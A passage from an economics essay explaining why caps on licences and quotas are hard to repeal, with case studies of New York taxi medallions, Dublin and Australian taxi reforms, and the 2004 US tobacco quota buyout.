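*Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik 1991) shows that a majority can reject a reform that would make most of them better off, even if nobody lobbies and nobody has invested anything. Suppose 100 people vote on a reform that would give 60 of them $200 each and take $200 each from the other 40, for a net gain of $4,000. If everyone knew whether they would gain or lose, the reform would pass by 60 votes to 40.

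But suppose only 40 of the winners know who they are. The other 60 voters know that 20 of them will gain $200 and 40 will lose $200, but not who will be in which group. Each has a one-in-three chance of gaining, and so expects to lose about $67 (($200 × 40 − $200 × 20) / 60). All 60 vote against the reform, and it fails. Because it fails, no one learns who the other 20 winners were, and the next vote has the same result.

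Uncertainty can also help a bad reform pass. In their other example, put into dollars, 10 people know they will gain $300 each. Of the other 90, 20 will gain $300 each and 70 will lose $67 each, but nobody knows which. Each of the 90 expects to gain about $15, so everybody votes in favour, and 70 people regret it. People can repeal a reform that disappoints them, but they learn nothing from one they rejected, which creates a bias towards keeping things as they are.

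Quota owners can be fairly sure that repeal would make their quota worthless, but they don't know how well they would do as farmers afterwards. An efficient Alberta farmer who wanted to double his herd from 100 cows to 200 would have had to spend another C$4.4 million on quota in 2022. Without the cap, he could have spent that money on cows and barns. Some such farmers might gain from repeal, but none can be sure of surviving competition from American imports. Even leaving aside the loss on their quota, this uncertainty explains why the more ambitious farmers side with the rest.

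The theory suggests that a government could reduce opposition by showing people how they would fare, perhaps by trying the reform in one region. This would achieve little in Olson's account, because the farmers already know what they would lose. It could even increase opposition under Coate and Morris's theory, if more holders learned from the trial that their investments would be worthless.

Fernandez and Rodrik cite Taiwan and South Korea in the early 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s, where authoritarian governments imposed freer trade against the opposition of businesses, which then became its strongest defenders. These cases fit Coate and Morris's theory equally well, since exporters would have invested in the new opportunities and then had something to defend. *Resistance to Reform* (2004), a later comment with the same title as Fernandez and Rodrik's paper, makes this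 point within their model and argues that uncertainty may make a reform more likely to pass and to last. So the four cases don't show which mechanism was at work, but they do suggest that opposition before a cap ends is a poor guide to opposition ten years later.

### Money already spent on lobbying

In *The Disinterest in Deregulation*, McCormick, Shughart and Tollison (1984) offered a reason why repeal attracts so little enthusiasm. If taxi drivers spent nearly $1 million each on lobbying to get their licences, the city lost that money when the cap began, and repeal cannot recover it. Repeal transfers $50,000 a year from each licence holder to passengers, and the city's only net gain is the value of the extra rides taken at lower fares. If that gain is only $5,000 a year for each licence, a reformer who cares about total wealth may decide to work on another cause.

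Passengers would see it differently, since they gain the whole $50,000 a year. Crew and Rowley replied in "Dispelling the Disinterest in Deregulation", a chapter of *The Political Economy of Rent-Seeking* (1988). Aidt and Hillman (2008), in *Enduring Rents*, cite their work for the point that repeal still changes who gains and who loses, even when it recovers none of the money spent. Most political fights are about such gains and losses, so the 1984 argument better explains why economists lose interest than why voters do.

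It is also doubtful that all the money is spent at the start. Poitras and Sutter (1997), in *The Efficiency Gains from Deregulation*, show that the argument works only if the original lobbyists did not foresee repeal. Aidt and Hillman consider the case where holders might lose a privilege and have to win it again. Suppose a licence earns $50,000 a year, a dollar next year is worth 95 cents today, and holders have a 90% chance each year of keeping the licence without a new fight. If rivals spend as much as the prize is worth, they spend $50,000 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.95), or about $345,000, in the first contest, compared with $1 million if the licence were perfectly secure.

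If every lost licence goes straight to a new contest, lobbyists spend the other $655,000, in present value, in later years, which brings the total back to $1 million. A lasting repeal just after the first contest would save that $655,000, so repeal can be worth a great deal when holders have to keep defending their privilege. A temporary repeal achieves much less, because the industry still has a reason to lobby for the cap if the government may restore it.

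### Politicians who benefit from the threat

In all these explanations, politicians respond to pressure from others. Holcombe (2019), in *Transitional gains and rent extraction*, argues that politicians may create the trap deliberately, not by mistake as Tullock thought. On this view, a trapped owner is useful to politicians because she will pay to avoid losing an asset worth $1 million. The Mises Institute's review of Holcombe's book on political capitalism describes legislators who threaten businesses with harmful laws to get donations. Munger makes a related point about officials who collect revenue by threatening to restrict access to permits.

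If Holcombe is right, we would expect politicians to talk about repeal often but rarely carry it out. We would also expect them to avoid promising never to repeal a cap, since a holder who feels completely safe has no reason to pay them. Olson's theory predicts the opposite, because a strong industry should demand the firmest promise it can get.

Canada's recent history supports Olson's view. Barichello's estimates suggest that repeal risk fell substantially between the 1980s and 2022, which is hard to explain if politicians profit from keeping farmers nervous. In June 2025, Parliament passed Bill C-202, which prohibits the foreign minister from agreeing in trade negotiations to let in more dairy, poultry or eggs at low tariffs, or to cut the tariffs on imports above those amounts. The House of Commons approved it by unanimous consent. A legislature that wanted to keep farmers paying for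 protection would be unlikely to limit the government's power to threaten that protection.

The law is weaker than it looks, because Parliament can repeal it like any other statute. Canada also faces pressure from the United States. The trade agreement between those two countries and Mexico came into force in July 2020 and required a joint review in July 2026. If all three countries confirm that they want to extend the agreement, it runs until 2042. Otherwise they must review it every year, and it expires in 2036 unless they agree to renew it. American dairy producers have long wanted better access to the Canadian market, and the reviews give the US government repeated chances to demand it. Farmers therefore still have good reason to stay organised, even though the threat comes from a foreign government.

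Promises like Bill C-202 also deepen the trap by lowering the risk of repeal. If a law cut owners' estimate of that risk from 3% to 1% a year, the price of the taxi licence that earns $50,000 a year would rise from $625,000 to about $833,000.

### Dividing the opposition

Permit holders will not always act together. *Economics and Politics of Alternative Institutional Reforms*, by Caselli and Gennaioli, compares two reforms in a model where some business owners are much better managers than others. Removing barriers to entry reduces the value of every existing business, so all the owners oppose it. Improving the financial system makes it easier for talented outsiders to borrow and buy a business. Owners who manage poorly can then sell at a better price, so some of them support the change. Once they have sold, they benefit from later competition, and a government may then find it easier to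 remove the barriers.

The same sequence is risky when lifting a cap. If a government makes permits easier to buy on credit, retiring owners sell at a good price and stop opposing repeal. But their permits pass to late buyers with large debts, who oppose repeal along with their lenders. As ambitious owners buy out the others, the permits also end up with fewer holders who each have more at stake, and by Olson's reasoning such a group is easier to organise.

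A government can avoid creating new opponents by buying permits from retiring owners and cancelling them, while issuing new ones that expire on a fixed date. Each sale removes an opponent without adding a late buyer who expects the permit to last forever. The likely supporters of this plan are farmers who lease their quota, young farmers who cannot afford to buy any, and owners close to retirement. Most of them have less money than the established owners, and some don't yet work in the industry, so they are unlikely to organise unless somebody else pays for it.

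## Letting permits lose their value without compensation: taxi medallions

New York City still limits taxis by law, and there are 13,587 medallions. But by 2024 a medallion had lost about nine-tenths of its peak value, because ride-hailing companies could sell much the same service without one. The city gave owners nothing while the price was falling. It started paying part of the cost in 2021, after thousands of drivers had fallen into debts they could not repay.

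### The rise to $1 million

New York City stopped issuing taxi licences in 1937. Unemployed men had crowded into the trade during the Depression, and the cap protected those already driving. Some holders let their licences lapse during the Second World War, which left a little under 12,000. The number stayed there until 1996, when the city began to auction new medallions.

The auctions gave the city a financial stake in the price of medallions. Between 2002 and 2014 it collected more than $850 million from selling medallions and taxing their resale, and its advertisements presented medallions as a better investment than shares. Some buyers at its 2013 auction paid over $1 million per medallion.

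Few of the drivers who bought medallions had that much money, so most borrowed, often from credit unions that specialised in the taxi trade. Many of the loans required only interest payments for a few years, after which the whole principal fell due. The owner then took out a new loan, usually a larger one because the medallion had risen in value. This worked as long as medallion prices kept rising.

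### How much of the peak was credit

Nobody recorded the scarcity rent of a medallion in 2014, so this section assumes a rent of $45,000 a year to divide the peak price between rent and credit. A higher or lower rent would change the results in proportion.

In the 1990s, the annual rent on a medallion was about 12% of its price. Later buyers who still wanted that return would have paid $375,000 for a rent of $45,000 a year. Buyers who accepted 5%, and saw no risk that the cap would fail, would have paid $900,000. On these figures, roughly the first $375,000 of the peak price was what cautious buyers would once have paid for the scarcity rent. The next $525,000 depended on buyers accepting a much lower return, partly because interest rates had fallen and partly because they trusted the cap. Any price above $900,000 required buyers to expect rents to grow or to get unusually cheap loans.

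Loan terms alone could account for much of the increase. At 4% interest, $45,000 a year covers the interest on a $1.125 million loan if the borrower repays none of the principal. If she has to repay the loan over 25 years, the same $45,000 supports a loan of only about $710,000. A buyer who thought only about her monthly payment could therefore bid over $400,000 more with an interest-only loan, even if the taxi earned no more than before.

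In 2019 *The New York Times* reported that medallion prices had risen fivefold between 2002 and 2014 while drivers' incomes had barely changed. Flat incomes among drivers who rent their cabs are only weak evidence of a bubble, because any growth in the medallions' economic rent would have gone to the owners. The collapse in prices doesn't show whether there was a bubble either, since credit became scarce and the economic rent shrank at the same time.

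### How ride-hailing got around the cap

Only cabs with a medallion may pick up passengers who hail them in the street. Other hired cars had to be booked in advance, and the city did not limit their number. The booking requirement protected the medallion's value for decades, because a person on a Manhattan corner had no quick way to book a car.

Uber started operating in New York in 2011. Passengers could book a car by phone and have it arrive within minutes, so the legal difference between a hail and a booking no longer mattered much to them. Medallion owners kept their exclusive right to pick up street hails, but that right was worth far less.

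Uber effectively ended the medallion cap by bypassing it, without a repeal. Medallion owners and their lenders therefore couldn't use their influence in the City Council to stop a bill, and legislators were not forced to decide whether to compensate anyone. A repeal would also have made it clear to buyers that their permits were about to become worthless, whereas people were still paying record prices for medallions two years after Uber arrived.

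The price of a New York taxi medallion fell from over $1 million in 2014 to $200,000 a few years later, according to ABC News' *NYC announces debt relief plan for struggling taxi drivers* (2022). Owners whose loans came due could not find new lenders. At least eight drivers died by suicide in 2018 as medallion values fell, according to Khalifeh's *Fare hikes on yellow taxi cabs could keep drivers out of poverty* (2026).

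Specialised lenders also fared badly. In 2018, federal regulators closed Melrose and LOMTO, two credit unions that had lent mostly against medallions. Together with a third, Bay Ridge, they cost the federal fund that insures credit union deposits about $765 million. Credit unions across the country pay into that fund, so part of the loss fell on institutions that had never made taxi loans. Medallion Financial survived by moving into other kinds of lending. Davis (2026), in *Medallion Financial Relocates to 9K SF at Hartz Group's 667 Madison Avenue*, reports the company's chief executive as saying that medallions are now less than 1% of its $3 billion portfolio.

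The city eventually limited the newcomers by pausing most new licences for hired cars after a 2018 law. The taxi regulator still reviews the pause regularly (New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission, 2026). Trips in cars working for the large apps grew by 4.9% between December 2024 and December 2025. If demand keeps growing while the city holds back licences, owners of licensed cars will be able to charge drivers more to rent them, and those cars will begin to gain the kind of scarcity value that medallions lost.

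### Relief for the late buyers

The city's first relief programme began in October 2021. It paid lenders up to $20,000 for each loan they restructured, and some owners in hardship could get another $9,000 towards their first payments, according to the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Medallion Relief Program* (2021). Gothamist reported that month that 90 drivers had cut their debts by $14 million in total. The New York Taxi Workers Alliance, the drivers' union, objected that a restructured loan could still cost $2,000 a month, leaving a driver with less than the minimum wage.

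Drivers then held a 15-day hunger strike outside City Hall. Zohran Mamdani, who is now the mayor, joined them, as Bhat (2026) describes in *Zohran Mamdani's Taxi Agenda Pulls Up to City Hall*. The strike ended in November 2021, when the city agreed to back the loans in a deal with Marblegate, an investment firm that had bought medallion loans in bulk. Repossessions did not stop at once. A few months later, the lender OSK told one driver that it would sell his medallion, according to The City, a local news site.

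The regulator authorised the new scheme in March 2022 (*TLC Authorizes Groundbreaking Taxi Medallion Debt Relief Program*), and owners could begin refinancing that September. The deal covered about 3,000 drivers who owed an average of $550,000. Lenders cut each loan to at most $200,000, and a $30,000 city grant lowered that maximum to $170,000. Lenders also gave up the right to pursue owners' homes and savings.

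The union announced that monthly payments would be no more than $1,122, according to Fox Business' *NYC taxi drivers see debt relief in enhanced program*. That is the monthly payment on a $170,000 loan at 5% over 20 years. But interest rates were rising, and in September the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission (2022) adopted a rule that allowed loans at up to 7.3% over 25 years. On those terms, the payment on the same amount is about $1,234.

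If an owner stops paying the loan, a $50 million reserve fund makes the payments, and it can also cover the shortfall if the lender sells the medallion for less than the debt. Officials called this a guarantee, but Marblegate Capital's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2025, warns investors that the city has no legal duty to repay the loans. The city must seek more money for the fund if the balance drops below half a year's payments, but that money still has to be approved by a vote.

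By the end of 2024 the two programmes had cancelled $473 million of debt for 2,042 owners, or about $232,000 each, according to the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Office of Financial Stability Annual Report 2024*. The city had paid about $66 million in grants and committed about $115 million in total, including the reserve fund. That total is less than 1% of the roughly $12 billion in value that medallions had lost since 2014, and about an eighth of what the city had collected from auctions and resale taxes.

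The amount of debt cancelled overstates what the lenders gave up in the deal. By the end of 2025 Marblegate had forgiven about $237 million on 1,544 medallions and received $44.5 million in grants. But it had bought most of its loans at a deep discount after the borrowers stopped paying, and it reports that it has typically made a gain when it settled them. The lenders who sold it those loans had already taken much of the loss.

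By the end of 2025, about 31% of the money owed on Marblegate's loans under the programme was in default. An owner who owes nearly $170,000 on a medallion worth $107,000, and whose house is safe, loses little by giving up the medallion. According to citymeetings.nyc's *Overview and impact of the Taxi Medallion Owner Relief Program* (2025), David Do, then head of the taxi commission, told the City Council that the city had always expected some owners to walk away from their loans once it guaranteed them. The reserve fund had fallen to about $30 million. If it keeps shrinking at the same pace, it will reach the half-year mark in about three years.

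Some owners got no help because the programme needed their lender's consent. Schisgall (2024) counted between 250 and 400 of them in *'I Don't See No Future'*. In testimony published by citymeetings.nyc (2025), the union's director, Bhairavi Desai, said about 200 loans remained, and over 200 drivers were still waiting in January 2026. A lender that could still claim a borrower's house had good reason to refuse $30,000 and a loan that gave it no claim on the house, so a voluntary programme had the most difficulty reaching the owners with the most to lose.

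### Prices and debts today

Medallions sold for an average of about $107,000 in 2025, up slightly from $104,000 in 2024, according to Marblegate, whose figures exclude foreclosures and estate sales. AutoMarketplace (2025), in *NYC Taxi Medallion Prices Climb 24%*, reported a larger rise, from $90,000 to $115,000 in a year. The bypass hurt medallions elsewhere even more. In Philadelphia, they sold for about $15,000 in March 2025, according to the Philadelphia Parking Authority's *Applications Completed in March 2025* (2025).

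Even $107,000 is a surprisingly high price for a New York medallion. Only 10,870 of the 13,587 medallions made even one trip in 2024, and owners had 3,885 in storage at the end of that year. With so many permits unused, the cap is not limiting the number of taxis on the road, and an extra permit should earn almost no rent. Part of the explanation is probably that taxis also need vehicles and drivers, and Marblegate blames shortages of both for the slow growth of its own fleet. Buyers may also expect medallions to become scarce again.

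Marblegate would gain a great deal if the city extended the cap to driverless cars. It owns about 2,147 medallions, most taken over from borrowers who defaulted, and has loans secured on another 1,802, which gives it a stake in 29% of the total. In its annual report, the company says that a January 2025 proposal could meaningfully raise the value of medallions. The proposal would require every driverless car run by a ride-hailing company to hold a medallion and have a human operator. The collapse in medallion prices replaced thousands of indebted owners with one large company that bought at low prices.

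Most yellow cab drivers own neither their car nor a medallion, so they received none of the debt relief. According to Khalifeh, the average driver takes home between $40,000 and $58,000 a year before tax. World Journal's *黃色計程車 營運成本4年漲16% 司機年收估沒6萬* (2026) reports that between late 2022 and May 2026, costs fell by about 6% for owner-drivers, partly because of lower loan payments, but rose by 24% for drivers who rent.

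In December 2022 the city raised fares, and the average cost of a ride went up by 23%. Weekly rents for cabs have since risen by 32%. More expensive cars and insurance explain some of the rise in rents, but Tullock's argument also predicts it, because the owner of a scarce permit can charge more for it when fares go up. The city is now considering regular fare increases tied to drivers' costs, according to Infobae's *Nueva York evalúa aumentar la tarifa de los taxis amarillos* (2026). Unless it also limits rents, some of the extra fare money will probably go to medallion owners.

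### What ending the limit would be worth

Baqaee and Sangani developed a way to use rents to estimate what the public gains when a government removes a cap, and applied it to New York's medallions. If a medallion earns a rent of $45,000 a year, one more taxi would add about $45,000 a year to the economy, because the driver, car and fuel would be worth that much more in a taxi than in their present use. Each further taxi adds less, since rents fall as taxis become more common, and additional taxis add nothing once the rent reaches zero.

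The total gain is therefore roughly the area of a triangle whose height is today's total rent on all permits and whose base is the proportional increase in permits that would bring the rent to zero. The method requires only the total rent and how fast rent falls as the number of permits grows, not a model of the whole economy.

For example, suppose 13,000 medallions each earn $45,000 a year in rent, or $585 million in total, and the rent would disappear if there were 40% more taxis. The net gain from ending the cap would be half of $585 million times 0.4, or about $117 million a year. This figure is proportional to both the assumed rent and the assumed 40%, so an actual estimate would depend on how well those were measured. Passengers would gain much more than $117 million, but most of their gain would be rent that the owners lose.

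The gain from repeal falls much faster than the rent does. At a 5% return, a medallion that costs $107,000 earns about $5,300 a year, roughly an eighth of the rent in the example. If the rent responds to extra taxis as before, adding only about 5% more taxis would remove it, and repeal would yield a gain of less than $2 million a year. Ride-hailing has already delivered most of the benefit of ending the cap, which helps explain why nobody campaigns to repeal what is left of it.

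The basic calculation assumes that extra taxis harm nobody. Baqaee and Sangani deal separately with caps that reduce some harm. The gain from lifting such a cap also depends on what people would pay to have less of the activity. In Manhattan the obvious harm is congestion, since every extra cab slows the others.

Gallick and Sisk (1984), in *Specialized Assets and Taxi Regulation*, proposed another reason a cap on taxis might be useful. They doubted that every taxi cap was simply a gift to drivers, since cities in many countries had regulated taxis for centuries. A passenger in a hurry cannot easily compare prices, and a driver can overcharge a stranger or take a long route. Locals can punish a dishonest driver by never using him again, but visitors cannot. Fixed fares reduce haggling but tempt drivers to refuse unprofitable trips, so somebody has to enforce the rules. Gallick and Sisk argued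 that mass production of cars destroyed the older means of enforcement and that entry restrictions replaced it.

A valuable permit can help with enforcement because the regulator can take it away, so a driver who owns a $1 million medallion has a great deal to lose by cheating a tourist. This argument is weak for New York, where most drivers rent their cabs and have no medallion to lose. Kay reports that Britain's Office of Fair Trading reviewed limits on taxi numbers and concluded that they made taxis neither better nor safer. Ride-hailing apps have since dealt with much of the cheating problem by showing the price in advance and recording the route.

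### What the courts decided

Medallion owners who could not stop ride-hailing companies politically tried to make cities compensate them. The leading case came from Chicago, where medallions sold for about $350,000 in 2013. In 2014 the city passed rules that let ride-hailing companies operate without medallions and under lighter regulation than taxis. Taxi owners sued, arguing that the city had taken their property without compensation, which the US Constitution forbids.

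The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, rejected the claim in 2016. Judge Richard Posner accepted that a medallion is property and that Chicago would have had to pay for any medallions it confiscated. But he wrote that a medallion gives its owner the right to run a taxi, not the right to stop other people from offering a different kind of ride. He compared the owners to a coffee shop that holds a city licence and demands compensation when a tea shop opens nearby.

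Milwaukee's case, which the same judges decided the same day, is closer to a true repeal. Milwaukee had frozen the number of taxi permits in the early 1990s, and by 2013 they were selling for up to $150,000. A state judge then ruled the cap unconstitutional, and in 2014 the city abolished it. The permit holders lost their case too, because the city had never promised to keep the cap. Another appeals court had ruled the same way in 2009, after Minneapolis opened its taxi market.

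In 2018 the appeals court that covers New York upheld the dismissal of a similar suit by credit unions and medallion owners. American cities can therefore let most permits lose their value without compensating the owners. The result might be different if a government had sold permits under a contract that promised to keep competitors out.

### Dublin's second licence

Dublin reversed the harm done by restrictive taxi licensing four years before Kay wrote that such harm is usually irreversible. Ireland had limited taxi licences since 1978, and by 2000 a Dublin licence cost around IR£90,000, or about €114,000. The shortage of cabs was notorious, but taxi owners had blocked most attempts to issue more licences.

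The government's first plan was to give each existing holder a second licence to sell or rent out, which Kay called ingenious. Suppose a licence costs €100,000 and doubling the number of taxis cuts the price to €50,000. A holder with two licences still owns €100,000 worth. New entrants would pay the compensation when they bought the second licences. However, owners would lose money if the price fell by more than half. The plan also leaves a cap in place, which the new buyers would have a reason to defend.

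Drivers of other hired cars, who would have got nothing, challenged the plan. In October 2000 the Irish High Court ruled that the government had no power to limit licences to protect existing holders. The next month the government opened the trade to anyone with a suitable car who met the licensing standards and paid a modest fee. Taxi drivers went on strike and blocked streets, but the government kept the new rules. The number of taxis in Dublin roughly tripled within two years.

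Irish courts also held that licence owners had no right to compensation. The government set up a panel to consider cases of extreme hardship, and the panel recommended payments of €3,000 to €15,000. A late buyer who had borrowed the full price got back at most about an eighth of that price.

The Dublin case supports Crandall's observation that courts and regulators sometimes remove caps that legislatures will not. The owners had enough political power to stop politicians from adding licences, but that power was of little use in court. The ruling then gave ministers a reason to open the market at once without having to defend the policy as their own.

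### Partial payments in Australia

Taxi licence values collapsed in Australia after Uber arrived, as they did in New York, but most Australian states paid owners something when they changed the law. A Melbourne licence had cost about A$500,000 at its peak around 2010. When Victoria abolished the cap in 2017, it paid metropolitan owners A$100,000 for their first licence and A$50,000 for each of up to three more. This favoured people who owned one or two licences over investors who owned many, but the owner of a single licence still received only a fifth of the peak price.

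New South Wales compensated taxi licence owners in two stages. It paid A$20,000 per licence, for up to two licences per owner, when it legalised ride-hailing in 2016, and a further A$150,000 for each Sydney licence when it lifted the remaining cap in 2023. By then, licences that had once sold for around A$400,000 had lost most of their value. An owner who kept a Sydney licence throughout received about two-fifths of the peak price in total. If an owner had already sold, the second payment went to the buyer, who may have paid very little for the licence.

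Western Australia bought back taxi licences in 2019 for up to A$250,000 each. Its formula took into account what owners had paid and when, so people who had bought recently received more than those who had already earned their money back. Such a formula is harder to administer than a flat payment because the state needs reliable records of old sales.

Passengers funded most of these payments. Victoria and New South Wales added a levy of about A$1 to each trip, and Western Australia charged a percentage of the fare. The levies applied to ride-hailing as well as taxis, so the people who gained from open entry compensated some of those who lost. Offsetting Behaviour's observation that voters reject visible payments of this kind doesn't hold here, perhaps because few passengers will campaign against such a small charge.

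Owners who thought these payments too small also sued Uber. In 2024 the company agreed to pay A$271.8 million to settle a class action by more than 8,000 taxi and hire-car owners and drivers, who claimed that it had entered the Australian market before the law allowed it. American owners, by contrast, had sued cities for allowing competition.

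## Buying out the holders: the 2004 US tobacco quota buyout

Tobacco quota owners did much better than New York's medallion owners, who got help only after they had lost most of their money. When the US Congress ended tobacco quotas in 2004, it promised the owners $7 per pound of quota, paid over ten years, which was close to the market price. It also paid the farmers who grew the tobacco, whether or not they owned any quota.

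### How the quotas worked

Congress began supporting crop prices in the farm acts of the 1930s, and from 1938 it limited the amount of tobacco that farmers could sell. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) guaranteed growers a minimum price. Each year it estimated how many pounds buyers would take at that price and set the national quota to match. Each quota owner had a share of the national quota, so the amount he could sell rose and fell with it.

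*The Post-Buyout Experience* (Dohlman, Foreman and Da Pra, 2009) describes how the price guarantee worked at auction. In 2004 the minimum was $1.69 a pound for flue-cured tobacco and $1.87 for burley, the two main types. If nobody bid above the minimum, a growers' cooperative bought the leaf with a government loan, stored it, and repaid the loan when it found a buyer. After 1982 the programme had to run at no net cost to taxpayers, so growers and buyers paid a fee to cover any losses.

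Quota was originally tied to particular farms. From 1962 a farmer could lease or buy it without farming the land it came from, though usually only within the same county. Only active growers could buy quota, but owners who retired could keep theirs, and their children could inherit it. By 2004 about 358,000 quota owners did not grow tobacco, compared with about 57,000 farmers who did. Growers leased more than half of the burley quota and about two-thirds of the flue-cured quota.

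### Why growers stopped defending the programme

American leaf had become expensive. In 2004 burley cost $4.38 a kilogram in the United States and $1.26 in Brazil, and the quality of foreign leaf was improving. Cigarette makers increased their share of foreign tobacco from 38% in 1995 to nearly 60% in 2004. Congress had tried to limit foreign tobacco in 1993 by requiring domestic manufacturers to use at least 75% American tobacco, but the law broke international trade rules, according to IATP's *The U.S. Tobacco Program*, and a weaker system of tariffs replaced it. Americans were also smoking less.

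Falling demand would have lowered the price in an ordinary market, but the programme kept the minimum price in place, so USDA cut the quota instead. Between 1996 and 2004 it cut burley quota by 54% and flue-cured quota by 47%. USDA Economic Research Service's *Long-Lived Tobacco Program To End* describes growers as locked in a "downward spiral", in which high prices reduced demand and lower demand led to smaller quotas.

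The quota cuts hurt tenants more than landlords. Growers had barns and machinery to pay for, so they bid against each other for the remaining quota. One agricultural adviser estimated that quota rents rose 65% between 1997 and 2001. Flue-cured production fell by about 45% over the same years. On those figures, a landlord whose quota shrank in line with production lost only about 9% of his rental income, while his tenant paid 65% more rent for each pound he could sell. Many growers came to support ending the quota programme, although Congress had created it to help them.

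Congress took over about $625 million of the programme's loan losses in 1999 and gave growers $860 million in emergency aid over the following years, so the programme's defenders could no longer say that it cost taxpayers nothing.

Most owners also had little at stake. Schmitz and colleagues put the rent on all tobacco quota in 2004 at $556 million, or about $1,300 a year for each of roughly 416,000 owners. The rent on Canadian milk quota is more than C$250,000 a year for each farm. By Olson's reasoning, the tobacco owners should have been hard to organise. But they lived in a handful of states whose members of Congress would generally support ending the programme only if the owners received compensation. A buyout suited both the landlords, who wanted payment before further cuts made their quota worth less, and the tenants, who wanted to stop paying rent.

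### The terms

The Congressional Research Service's *Tobacco Quota Buyout Proposals in the 108th Congress* compares the House and Senate bills. The House bill would have paid quota owners $7 a pound and growers $3, at a cost of $9.6 billion to the federal treasury. The Senate bill would have paid them $8 and $4, at a cost of $12 billion to tobacco manufacturers and importers. The final law used the House's payment rates but charged manufacturers and importers, as the Senate had proposed. Philip Morris and many public health advocates had wanted Congress to give the Food and Drug Administration power over tobacco at the same time, but Congress did not do so until 2009.

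Owners received $7 for each pound of quota they held in 2002, paid at 70 cents a year for ten years starting in 2005. Growers received $3 for each pound they produced under quota, paid at 30 cents a year. A farmer who used his own quota received both. Manufacturers and importers paid about $10.1 billion, including $0.5 billion to help cooperatives dispose of surplus leaf. Each company paid according to its market share. In return for the payments, quotas and guaranteed prices ended, and anyone could grow tobacco anywhere.

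The buyout based payments on the quota people held and the tobacco they grew in 2002, so no one could increase their share by buying quota or planting more while Congress debated it.

Munger's warning that nobody has much reason to keep paying former holders applies to any buyout spread over ten years. Tobacco owners could avoid this risk by selling their future payments to a bank for a smaller lump sum. A bank that has bought ten years of payments is also better able than a retired farmer to hold the government to its promise. Brown (2013), in *The End of the Tobacco Transition Payment Program*, reports that many owners sold, and that by 2012 the government had paid $4.11 billion directly to former owners and $1.74 billion to growers. The last payment was due in January 2014.

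### Whether the holders were overpaid

The $7 exceeded the market price of quota, but it was paid in ten yearly instalments of 70 cents, which were worth about $5.41 in 2004 at a 5% return. The table compares that value with other valuations of a pound of quota, using the same return and the 60-cent rent that growers paid shortly before the programme ended.

| Basis | Value per pound in 2004 |
|---|---|
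| What owners received: 70 cents a year for ten years | $5.41 |
| Highest market price | $6.00 |
| Rent of 60 cents a year for ten years | $4.63 |
| Rent of 60 cents, shrinking by 7.6% a year | $4.76 |
| Rent of 60 cents a year for ever | $12.00 |

If quota had kept falling as fast as flue-cured quota did between 1996 and 2004, with no change in rent per pound, owners received about 14% more than the shrinking rent they gave up was worth. They received about 10% less than the market price, although speculation about a buyout had probably raised that price. Neither difference is large for a calculation this rough.

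Schmitz and colleagues are more critical, estimating that the buyout overpaid by $407 million a year because it paid $962 million a year for quota that earned $556 million. This comparison treats each payment as replacing one year's rent, but the payments stopped after ten years and the rent might have continued. It is fair only if quota would have become worthless in 2015 anyway. Schmitz and colleagues also cite Leerberg, a legal scholar who thought the buyout paid too little and that owners should have received $1.26 a pound each year. Ten such payments would have had a present value of $9.73 a pound, which is reasonable only if owners could have expected the rent to last for several decades.

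Much of the difference between $962 million and $556 million went to growers rather than owners, through the $3 payments, which came to $291 million a year. A grower who leased all his quota lost no quota in the buyout and no longer had to pay rent for it. The best argument for paying him is that he had built barns and bought machinery for a crop he might now have to abandon. Growers and owners also gave up about $2 billion that cigarette companies would have paid them by 2010 under an earlier legal settlement with the states, so the buyout was worth less to them than its total suggests.

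The economist E. C. Pasour objected to any payment, arguing that quota had a price but was never legally protected property. American courts later took a similar view of taxi permits. The usual moral argument for paying owners is that late buyers paid full price. That argument fits the tobacco case poorly, because owners who did not farm had either inherited their quota or kept it after they stopped farming. Some retired farmers had bought their quota while working, but the heirs had paid nothing. Congress paid everyone the same rate, probably because the alternative was to examine the history of more than 400,000 holdings.

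### What happened to the farms

The number of tobacco farms fell by more than half in the year after the buyout. Prices fell by over 20%, and production of the two main types dropped to 584 million pounds in 2005, the lowest in decades. Between 2004 and 2007, the average flue-cured farm grew from 32 acres of tobacco to 84, and the average burley farm from 5 to 10.5. Growers could no longer rely on a guaranteed price, so most began to sign contracts with buyers before the harvest.

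Dohlman and colleagues took these figures from USDA's regular farm surveys. They compare farms before and after the buyout, with no control group of farms that kept their quotas, and caution that the buyout did not cause every change. Demand was already falling, and a weaker dollar helped exports after 2004.

By 2008 farmers were growing almost as many acres of flue-cured tobacco as in 2004, but over a third fewer acres of burley. Quota rents help explain the difference. Dohlman and colleagues calculate that the buyout payment of $7 a pound equalled 16 years of average rent for flue-cured quota and 21 years for burley, which implies rents of about 44 and 33 cents a pound. A flue-cured grower who leased all his quota at 44 cents kept $1.40 of the $1.84 price in 2004 and the whole price of $1.47 a year later. He gained 7 cents a pound, but would have gained 23 cents if his rent had been 60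 cents. A burley grower who leased all his quota at 33 cents kept $1.66 before the buyout and $1.56 after it.

Growers who had used their own quota bore the full fall in price, since they had no quota rent to save. They received their $7 a pound whether or not they planted tobacco, so those who could not cover their costs had little reason to carry on. The payments probably sped up growers' exit from tobacco.

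Tobacco farming also became more efficient. A University of Illinois study by Barrett Kirwan and two co-authors, summarised in ScienceBlog's *Tobacco farmers a model for deregulation*, found that the number of tobacco farms in Kentucky fell from just over 40,000 to about 8,500 over ten years, while productivity rose by 44%. Productivity dropped at first because farmers stopped investing when they heard about the buyout. Yield per acre barely changed nationally after 2004, so most of the improvement must have come from using less labour and equipment per acre, or from better farmers taking over the crop. A study of one state cannot show how much of this would have happened without the buyout, but quotas that rarely moved between counties had clearly stopped the best growers from expanding.

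### Peanuts and Ontario tobacco

Congress had bought out peanut quotas two years earlier. Owners received 55 cents a pound over five years, about $1.3 billion in total, from general tax revenue. As with tobacco, most of the money went to people who did not grow the crop. About 75,000 people owned peanut quota, but the country had fewer than 9,000 peanut farms.

The pressure came from trade agreements, which were gradually opening the American market to cheaper imports. Peanut growers accepted the change partly because they got something in return. Growers anywhere could now claim a guaranteed price of $355 a ton, compared with $610 for quota peanuts under the old system, and farms with a history of growing peanuts received a fixed yearly payment. Prices fell by about 30% and the number of peanut farms by a third over several years. Imports fell from 203 million pounds to 75 million in the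 first year, and in 2008 farmers harvested the largest crop on record. But a fixed payment attached to farmland tends to raise the land's price, so Congress may have replaced one small transitional gain with another.

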